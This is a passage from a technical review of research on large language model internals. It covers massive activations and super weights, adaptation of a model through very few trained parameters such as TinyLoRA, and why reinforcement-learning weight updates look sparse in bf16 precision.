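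Li and colleagues tested the first steps of this account by intervening on the token at position 10. It became a new attention sink when they stopped it from attending to earlier tokens, and also when they amplified its deviation from the average attention output. Enlarging the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so the vector's size alone was not the cause. The first two interventions also produced sinks in Llama-3-8B.

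This account also explains an earlier finding, cited by Li and colleagues, that a token repeated many times triggers massive activations too. Averaging identical tokens does not reduce their variance, so a repeated token still resembles a first token.

### Why the spike becomes so large

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) identified the same layer of Llama-2-7B as the source of the spike. They number attention and feed-forward parts separately, so their block 4 is the feed-forward part of layer 1. The spike persists because each block only adds to the residual stream, and later blocks add little to the affected dimensions. Near the end, block 62 cancels the spike by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

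Their explanation of the spike's size starts from the formula for a neuron:

h = Swish(x·g) × (x·u)

Here *g* and *u* are the neuron's gate and up-projection weights. In the neurons that produce the spikes, they point in nearly the same direction. If *u* is roughly *c* times *g*, and x·g is positive and large enough for Swish to have little effect, then

h ≈ c(x·g)²

The activation grows with the square of the input's component in this direction, so a component of 20 produces 400 times the activation of a component of 1. The down-projection can enlarge the result further.

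Sun and colleagues also found that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. Because a first token attends only to itself, each attention part applies a fixed linear transformation to it, which turns its vector towards the direction that triggers the massive activation. Full stops and line breaks can trigger massive activations at later positions because some early heads attend mainly to the token itself there.

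This account complements Li and colleagues' explanation. High variance distinguishes the first token from later ones but would not by itself make almost every possible first token point in the same direction, whereas a fixed transformation could.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, place more emphasis on the normalisation step before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, they trace the spike to layer 7, where the learned scaling factors enlarge the first token's vector more than those of other tokens. The feed-forward block then amplifies it much further. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token to its input, so a fixed first vector alone cannot explain the spike. *House of Cards* (2024) also traces massive activations to a feed-forward block, mainly in Llama-3-8B.

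In each account, the jump is sudden and happens early in the network. Shi and colleagues attribute it to a single layer in every model, but Sun and colleagues found that two feed-forward blocks were responsible in Qwen2.5-7B.

### How massive activations grow in training

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied saved checkpoints of the Pythia models and small models of 51 million parameters that they trained themselves. They found that the largest activations typically grow, reach a peak and then decline or level off. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, largely controls this pattern.

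In one experiment, training continued from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation on the sink token kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even though the learning rate stayed constant. The largest activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling. Across separate runs, its peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the weight decay strength, so quadrupling λ should halve the peak.

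Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation was 3,818 with ordinary weight decay and 12,275 without any, but the model without weight decay had slightly worse perplexity, so a larger maximum activation does not indicate a better model.

Training may favour large activations because they dampen gradients at the sink. Many tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalisation reduces the gradient at a token in proportion to the overall size of its vector, so a large vector dampens this accumulation. McClendon and colleagues removed large entries one at a time and found that the gradient changed as this relationship predicts. But in their small model, the largest entry contributed only about 5% of the vector's overall size, and the damping came from many large entries together.

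Chance largely determines which dimension develops the spike. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained with different random seeds, had no dimensions in common among their three largest. In one of them, the final three were already in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. If some skill needed a particular dimension, we would not expect the largest dimensions to vary so much between seeds.

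### Critical neurons and super experts

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for small critical sets of neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set neurons to zero cumulatively, one at a time from the highest-ranked down, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

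This took between 3 and 45 neurons. Three were enough in Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-7B. Perplexity rose from 10.2 to about 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B and from 10.0 to about 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. Guessing evenly among all tokens in the vocabulary would give a perplexity of at most a few hundred thousand, so Gemma-7B was assigning almost no probability to the correct tokens. In Qwen2.5-32B, 45 neurons raised perplexity only from 7.4 to 101, and the search found no set of up to 1,000 neurons that raised it a hundredfold.

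Qin and colleagues use "neuron" in an unusual sense, apparently counting each output of a weight matrix as one. Most of their critical neurons are outputs of down-projections. Zeroing such an output removes everything that one feed-forward block writes to one dimension of the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, this has the same effect as zeroing 14,336 weights, which may include a super weight.

Their percentages are also hard to interpret. For Llama-3-8B, they report that five neurons make up 2.21 of every hundred million neurons, which implies a total of 226 million. But the model has only 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the usual sense, and its weight matrices have only about 1.4 million outputs in total.

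Severe damage often appears only when the whole set of critical neurons is removed. Llama-3.2-1B has four such neurons and an initial perplexity of 17.9. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Testing the neurons one at a time would have made them all seem unimportant.

Normalisation could explain this if each of the four contributes to a massive activation, since one remaining spike might still dominate the vector. Another experiment by Qin and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Halving the activations of seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6.1, reversing their signs raised it to 25.8, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. The model coped much better with large activations of the wrong sign than with none, which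 suggests that the size of these activations matters more than any detailed information they carry.

The collapse affected every ability that Qin and colleagues measured. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and code. They scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice questions because they no longer produced answers in the required format. After the edit, Llama-3.3-70B responded to simple questions with strings of backslashes.

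Mixture-of-experts models can also depend on a few whole experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 began to produce repetitive output and lost their ability to reason when the researchers removed a handful of "super experts". Removing three other experts as a control changed perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. The super experts were largely the same on English web pages, Chinese exam questions, maths problems and code, whereas the high-scoring neurons that Cherilyn and Safaai found in Llama-3.1-8B changed substantially with the type of text.

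### Do all language models have super weights?

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on ten models. Subramanian and colleagues report using the positions that Yu and colleagues published for five of the models, and they chose the two weights with the largest magnitudes for the other five.

| Model | Weights removed | How chosen | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
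|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Published positions | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Published positions | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Published positions | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Published positions | 8.08 | Too large to compute |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Published positions | 7.44 | Too large to compute |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Magnitude | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Magnitude | 9.51 | 9.51 |
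| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Magnitude | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Magnitude | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Magnitude | 24.08 | 24.04 |

The first five rows are a strong replication, although the paper contradicts itself about how it chose the OLMo weights. Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the other five rows that the effect does not apply to all language models.

However, those five results mainly show that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. Yu and colleagues had already found that removing 7,000 other large weights from Llama-7B does little harm, so there was no reason to expect much from removing the two largest. A fair test would be to find matching spikes in the inputs and outputs of each model's down-projections and remove the weights that connect them. An even simpler test for Llama-3.1-8B would be to remove the weights in the same positions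 as those whose removal ruins Llama-3-8B. The two models have the same architecture, and Qin and colleagues found that the same seven neurons were critical in the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3.

Qin and colleagues also found critical sets of neurons in versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, three of the models in which Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect. In the two Llama models, only removing all four critical neurons caused a collapse. Removing a single weight does less than removing the neuron it feeds, so these two models may have no single weight whose removal would cause a collapse.

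A weight that consistently produces a large activation spike is also not necessarily a super weight, meaning one whose removal ruins the model. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found nine weights that produced the largest activation spikes in every passage, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for that model.

Models also differ in how much they depend on their massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting these activations to zero seriously damaged LLaMA-2-7B and moderately damaged Falcon-7B, but did not appear to harm Falcon-2-11B. Most models without gated feed-forward blocks also tolerated the change. The paper found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged, although the damage showed a weak tendency to be worse where the activations rise and fall abruptly.

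Models can also learn to work without large spikes. Sun and colleagues trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with different kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio (how common sinks are) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each part | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each part | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each part, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
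| A bounded function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The alternatives reduced the largest activation by 86% to 98% without making perplexity worse. Attention sinks remained common, so a model can create them without large spikes. When Sun and colleagues replaced gated feed-forward blocks with older, ungated ones, the largest activation was still 3,369. Massive activations therefore do not require the gated design, even though it explains how they arise in Llama-2-7B.

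### A constant that the network relies on

These experiments suggest that a super weight helps supply a nearly fixed signal that later layers depend on. The massive activation appears in the same place whatever the text is about, and normalisation makes the first token's vector almost identical across inputs. Attention heads can then attend to that token by default. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that massive activations do not form when a model has explicit trainable biases in its attention. The massive activation therefore seems to act as a substitute for a bias missing from the model's design.

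If the signal really is constant, replacing it with its average should do little harm. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) fixed the dimensions that carry massive activations at their average values in one layer of Phi-2, which raised the loss by 0.086 (about a 9% increase in perplexity). This is only indirect support, because Tuomi's interventions generally skip the first 16 tokens and so appear to leave out the largest spikes.

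Tuomi also found that Phi-2 relies on a more widely distributed constant, the average direction of its residual stream. This direction normally keeps most feed-forward neurons switched off, and removing it at layer 10 made about nine times as many of them strongly active. Super weights may thus be an extreme case of a more general reliance on constants, which could also explain why restoring the massive activation repairs only part of the damage.

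Like the shared bias in the door-and-window network, a super weight is necessary for almost everything the model does, not just for one ability. Training only super weights is also a poor way to teach the model something new, since Subramanian and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. If researchers removed a super weight and tested only arithmetic, the collapse in scores might lead them to conclude that they had found where the model does arithmetic, even though its scores in spelling or geography would have collapsed too.

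## Adapting a model through very few trainable numbers

The methods that adapt a model with the fewest trained numbers use each number to change millions of weights at once, rather than singling out important weights such as super weights.

### From two thin matrices to one number

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a narrower task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes each weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

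W′ = W + AB

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, A has *d* rows and *r* columns, and B has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small, so AB reduces the input to *r* numbers and then expands them into *k* outputs. A and B have r(d + k) entries in total, and even at rank 1 they can change every weight in W.

LoRA cannot train fewer than *d* + *k* numbers per matrix. LoRA-XS, which Bałazy and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this limit by reusing directions that the matrix already has. Any matrix is a sum of terms that each detect one direction in the input and write one direction to the output with a certain strength. LoRA-XS takes the *r* strongest terms and trains only a small matrix R that mixes them:

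W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

U holds the input directions, V the output directions and Σ the strengths, and all three stay frozen. R has r² entries however large W is.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with TinyLoRA, which builds R from fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

Σᵢ means a sum over *i*, while the Σ next to U is a matrix. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random *r* × *r* matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ, which many weight matrices can share.

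Suppose *r* is 2, the two strengths are 10 and 6, and the single random matrix P has rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.8). Setting the one trained number to 0.01 raises the first term's strength from 10 to 10.05 and the second's from 6 to 6.048. It also creates two weak cross-connections between the terms, of −0.12 and 0.018. Doubling the trained number doubles all four changes. Nearly every weight changes because the directions spread across the whole matrix.

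| Method | Trained numbers for one 4,096 × 14,336 matrix | Trained numbers for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 58.7 million | 7.6 billion |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 18,432 | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 1 | 196 |
| TinyLoRA, one number shared by all matrices | 1, shared | 1 |

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Low Can You Go* that TinyLoRA with full sharing trains the model in a random subspace of the changes that LoRA-XS can make. It therefore resembles the experiments that measure intrinsic dimension, except that it stays within each matrix's strongest directions. A 13-number TinyLoRA moves many weights together along 13 directions instead of training 13 individual weights.

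### Thirteen numbers and a maths test

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own solutions and receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used an RL algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem (here four) and scores each one against the others:

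advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the four answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all four answers get the same reward, the problem provides no training signal.

The model started at 76% accuracy. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised it to 91% with reinforcement learning (RL), but only to 83% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. Training even a single number with RL added about 4 points, whereas SFT worked best with at least a million numbers. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap between RL and SFT.

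They then trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the model on six benchmarks, including competition problems:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Average of all six | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

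On average, training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87%. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct needed more, with 16 numbers giving 29% of the full improvement and 252 giving 80%. Across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters might need only a handful for many tasks, though this extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

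A single small adapter can also have too little capacity. *BoostLoRA* (2026) reports that one TinyLoRA levels off at 87.2% on GSM8K for the 3-billion-parameter model. Training a series of them, each on the problems the model still got wrong, raised accuracy to 89.1%.

### How large the gain is

Before further training, the same 7-billion-parameter model scores 76% on GSM8K in one part of the paper and 88.2% in the table of harder benchmarks. The gain from training 13 numbers is about 15 points over the lower baseline but 3.6 over the higher one. Morris and colleagues took the higher baseline, along with the full fine-tuning results, from another group's paper. The two set-ups may have differed in the prompt, the permitted length or how they extracted the final answer. If a strict check rejects correct answers in the wrong format, a model can gain many points just by learning the format.

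Kulkarni and colleagues tested TinyLoRA on ten models, using the same grader for training and evaluation. Before any TinyLoRA training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7% on GSM8K and 75.4% on MATH-500 in their set-up. Its average on the six benchmarks was already 51.4%, higher than the 50.1% that Morris and colleagues report after training 13 numbers. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained up to four numbers with GRPO, the model's GSM8K score changed by at most 0.4 points.

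Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment is not an exact replication, because they trained on harder problems than GSM8K's, shared the numbers across all matrices and set the learning rate by a formula instead of searching for the best one. But their results make it doubtful that 13 numbers raise this model's mathematical ability by 15 points.

The gains were clearer for models without instruction tuning. Training four numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 6.9 points and training 256 raised it by 16.9, compared with 28.5 for a LoRA with 81 million. These scores come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Gains were much smaller with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained this model on the full MATH dataset, GRPO with one, two or four numbers changed its greedy accuracy on MATH-500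 by between −0.1 and 1.6 points. Much of the improvement from training so few numbers may therefore come from making the model's choices less random.

Training up to four numbers had far less effect on other model families, changing the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. The problems were very hard for these models, so in at least 90% of cases all four sampled answers got the same reward and provided no training signal. But a large LoRA trained with the same algorithm raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K by about 19 points for both Llama and Mistral, so the remaining signal was enough to learn from. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that TinyLoRA's random subspace apparently contains no useful direction for these models.

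Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which could explain the difference.

### Why RL might need fewer numbers

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RL and SFT by how much information the model has to absorb in each. An example solution contains the reasoning, but also the author's wording, layout and choice of method. SFT penalises the model for every token it fails to predict, whether or not that token affects the answer. In RL, the reward only indicates whether an answer was right, so it carries at most one bit, and *k* sampled answers to a problem provide at most *k* bits of useful information.

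Three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers each could provide up to 90,000 bits, while 13 numbers in a 16-bit format can store only 208, so the totals alone cannot explain the result. The argument depends more on rewards separating useful features from irrelevant ones. If careful arithmetic leads to correct answers and a particular opening phrase makes no difference, careful arithmetic will receive higher rewards on average, while the effect of the phrase will cancel out over many samples. SFT does not separate the two, so a small adapter may use its limited capacity to imitate the phrase.

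*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a similar information-based argument for why ordinary LoRA can match full fine-tuning under RL even at minimal rank. However, RL also differs from SFT in that the model trains on its own text instead of someone else's. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently if it used the model's own outputs.

An experiment by Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, suggests that this difference matters. They first trained a teacher with RL and a much larger LoRA. A student with a TinyLoRA then generated its own answers and received feedback from the teacher on every token. This feedback contains far more information than a single reward, yet the student reached about 10% higher training rewards on maths problems than a TinyLoRA trained directly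 with RL for the same number of steps. A small adapter can therefore benefit from a detailed signal, at least when the signal concerns text the model generates itself.

The form of the example solutions also affects how many numbers SFT needs to train. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) trained Gemma-3 models on GSM8K with different styles of reasoning and 20 to 30 sizes of LoRA. It concluded that better reasoning chains reduce the number of dimensions that must be trained. SFT may therefore have needed a million numbers in Morris and colleagues' experiment partly because of the solutions they used.

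### Short updates and guarantees

Zhu and colleagues used TinyLoRA because a short update makes it possible to prove that a model has learned more than its training examples. An update of C bits can produce at most 2^C different models. With few possible models and many training problems, it is unlikely that any of them does much better on those problems than on new ones. Leaving out smaller terms, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems is

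training accuracy − √(C ln 2 / 2m)

where *m* is the number of training problems. Their maths dataset had 456,285 problems, so an update of 5,000 bits would lower the guarantee by about 6 percentage points. An update of 6 million bits, roughly what a heavily compressed rank-1 LoRA might need, would lower it by more than 200 points and guarantee nothing.

With each trained number rounded to one of five values (about 2.3 bits), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had useful accuracy guarantees in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of the trained student's. Small updates can therefore work outside maths too, although the guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution.

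Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the model new capabilities. But the guarantee would be equally strong if the update only made the model use an ability it already had, because that change would also carry over to new problems.

### New ability or existing ability

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the required knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes RL in its subtitle as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". One of Kulkarni and colleagues' results fits this view well. They trained two numbers with a gradient-free search, which raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K from 41.5% to 68.8%, partly by stopping a repetition loop that had spoiled many of the model's answers.

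Bias-only tuning freezes all the weight matrices and trains only the biases. Ben Zaken and colleagues (2022) showed that this can be competitive with full fine-tuning on some tasks. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, which act as biases added to the residual stream after a layer. Each vector has one number per dimension of the stream and is the same for every token.

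In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training a single vector added after the last layer closed more than half the accuracy gap between the original model and the fully trained one on six maths benchmarks. Because no later layer processes the vector, it can only raise or lower the probabilities of tokens. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, without any training, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Adding this word gives the model no new mathematical knowledge, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems.

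In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector mainly made "Step" more likely and closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors at earlier layers affected more than the opening word. The one before Qwen's final layer worked mostly through the feed-forward part and made words such as "calculations" more likely in place of "solution", which may keep the model from ending its reasoning too early.

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the original Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from vectors trained on it directly. For the 7-billion-parameter models the figure was 55%, and vectors from the maths version made the instruction-tuned one worse. The partial transfer suggests that some of these vectors act on features the models share from pretraining.

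These results explain much of the gain from very small updates, but they do not rule out RL adding new abilities. Larger adapters often achieve more, and a change in the opening word does not explain that difference. Researchers have also begun to use TinyLoRA to change the style of a model's behaviour. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies it to a robot-control model to adjust how high the robot holds an object while carrying it.

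### Training the weights that matter most

If training 13 numbers can improve a model, training the individual weights with the largest effects might work even better. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on two OLMo models, using 2,251 four-choice school science questions. They call thousands of weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so most of the trained weights were probably unusually large weights rather than super weights.

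| Trained part | Trained numbers | OLMo-1B accuracy | OLMo-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| "Super weights" | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| "Super weights" and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random weights in down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
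| LoRA on attention, rank 8 | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |
| LoRA on down-projections, rank 8 | 1.3 million | 68.77% | not tested |

Training the supposedly most important weights reduced accuracy to chance, while training the same number of random ones improved it slightly. A weight can be important, in that zeroing it damages the network, without being useful to train. If a weight mainly supplies a constant signal to the whole network, there may be no smaller change to it that improves performance on the task.

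Subramanian and colleagues argue that training isolated weights fails because the surrounding weights stay frozen. But the random weights were just as isolated, so isolation cannot explain why only the large weights caused a collapse. They also calculate that 8,192 individual weights cover only about six millionths of a typical fine-tuning subspace. The same calculation gives an even smaller share for 13 random directions, so it does not explain why TinyLoRA can work.

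Their other explanation is more plausible. The gradient for a down-projection weight is proportional to its neuron's activation, and the curvature to the square of that activation. If one neuron's activation is 300 and another's is 0.5, the loss curves 360,000 times as steeply along the first neuron's weight, other things being equal. A step that is harmless for an ordinary weight can therefore be far too large for a super weight.

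Direct measurements support this only weakly. In a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the curvature at candidate super weights was on average 2.48 times that at random weights, but the median ratio was 0.86, so most candidates were no more sensitive than random weights. But the largest ratio was 74.5, and a few very sensitive weights might be enough to ruin a training run.

This makes the learning rate a serious confounder. Subramanian and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 throughout and don't report tuning it. Their optimiser, a version of Adam, moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate at every step, however large its gradient is. Over about 420 steps, a weight could move by up to 0.04. If that weight multiplies an activation of 300, the output would change by about 12, compared with 0.02 for an activation of 0.5. In one run on OLMo-1B, the training loss rose from 2.00 to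 201.92, as we would expect if the steps were too large. A low enough learning rate would have left accuracy near the original 60.65%, so the fall to 25% can't be due to a limit of the weights themselves.

The ranking of the successful methods is also uncertain. The result for random weights comes from one run on OLMo-1B. LoRA on attention reached 66.88% in the run shown in the table but averaged 62.90% over ten other runs, which is below the score for random weights. On OLMo-7B, the ten-run average was 66.05%, worse than the untrained model.

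Subramanian and colleagues also looked for critical positions in LoRA's weight changes. They found the 1,000 positions where a trained LoRA had changed OLMo-1B's attention weights most, then trained with those positions frozen. Accuracy averaged 62.77% over three runs, compared with 62.72% without freezing. The fine-tuning update did not depend on its largest entries, even though removing two weights can wreck the pretrained model.

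## Which weights fine-tuning changes

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after fine-tuning. If it is high, training appears to have selected a small subnetwork without a mask or an adapter.

### The subnetwork that RL seems to choose

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. The RL group includes methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After about 8,000 steps of RL, DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights at their original values.

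The changes were spread over all the layers, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The matrices of changes had more than 99% of the maximum rank, so they did not have the low-rank form that LoRA imposes. The finding about rank is weak, because even slight noise, such as rounding error, gives a matrix full rank.

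Mukherjee and colleagues then restarted from the original model and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. With DPO, average accuracy on five reasoning tasks was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for full training. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for full training. The partly and fully trained models agreed to within 0.00001 on 94.0% of their weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME, and to within 0.0001 on all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training the subnetwork alone nearly reproduces the fully trained model.

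The match in weights overstates how closely the two runs agree, because the frozen weights match automatically: the full run left them unchanged too. If the mask covered about 20% of the weights, as in many of the published models, then a third to a half of the trained weights ended up at different values. A tolerance of 0.0001 is also very loose. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured three RL runs. In two of them, 94% and 99.99% of the weights ended up within 0.0001 of their starting values, so the untrained model would also nearly match the trained one by this standard.

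The retraining experiment also had no control using a random subset of the same size. This matters because *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* found that large enough random subsets reliably work for RL.

The set of changed weights was partly repeatable across runs. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 23% by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable structure that determines which weights RL changes.

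### What a 16-bit number can record

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two to three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the number. Between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, the gap is 2ᵉ⁻⁷.

| Weight | Gap between neighbouring bf16 values | Steps of 0.000001 needed to change the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 61 |
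| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | about 4 |

A single step of 0.000001, a common size in RL, is too small to change the bf16 value of either weight. Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in fp32, a more precise 32-bit format, and rounds it to bf16 for each pass through the network. Steps add up in the fp32 copy, and the bf16 value changes once their total exceeds half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values. Without the fp32 copy, rounding would erase every step of this size, and neither weight would ever change.

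The table assumes that every step moves a weight in the same direction. If the direction is random instead, 1,000 steps typically leave a weight only about √1000, or 32, steps from where it started. That distance, 0.000032, is enough to change the stored value of a weight near 0.001 but not of one near 0.02. So the weights that look changed after a run should mostly be those that started small or that training pushed consistently in one direction.

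*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) confirmed that the gradients are not sparse, as about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these experiments. A change has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in bf16, so only weights smaller than about 0.0008 should visibly change in one step. In five language models, 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that, and about 99% looked unchanged after each step.

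In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two copies directly while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Between consecutive updates of the text-generating copy, more than 99.4% of the fp32 values changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 values did. The share was 2.4% with fp16, whose values are more closely spaced, and 0.07% with an 8-bit format. The same training step can therefore look dense or extremely sparse depending on the number format. These figures describe single updates, so they are not comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' figures for whole runs.

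Measured sparsity also depends on the tolerance used to compare weights. Mukherjee and colleagues count two values as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than that, so the test misses real changes in small weights, which are the first to change. When they tightened the tolerance to 0.00000001, sparsity fell by up to 30 percentage points. For one maths model, it fell from 80.8% to 52.5%.

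Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore used a tolerance proportional to each weight, small enough that two bf16 values count as equal only if they are identical. They found 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Estimates still differ for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. Zhu and colleagues report 54% of its weights unchanged, and Yu and colleagues 77%. The published DeepScaleR weights are in fp32, and Yu and colleagues rounded them to bf16 before comparing. If Zhu and colleagues did not, their test would have counted changes that rounding removes, which probably explains the difference.

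Zhu and colleagues also report that the sparsity largely disappears at higher learning rates, though they give no figures. They cite a similar finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) for models stored in fp32. RL therefore appears to change nearly all of a model's weights, most of them by too little to register in bf16. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the weights in the PRIME run as "untouched" throughout training, but this is very unlikely to be true of the fp32 copy.

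### Why SFT looks denser

Precision alone does not explain why RL updates look so much sparser than SFT updates, since both usually end up in bf16. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. RL trains the model on its own answers, which already have a high probability under the model, unlike most SFT text, so learning from them should require little change to the weights.

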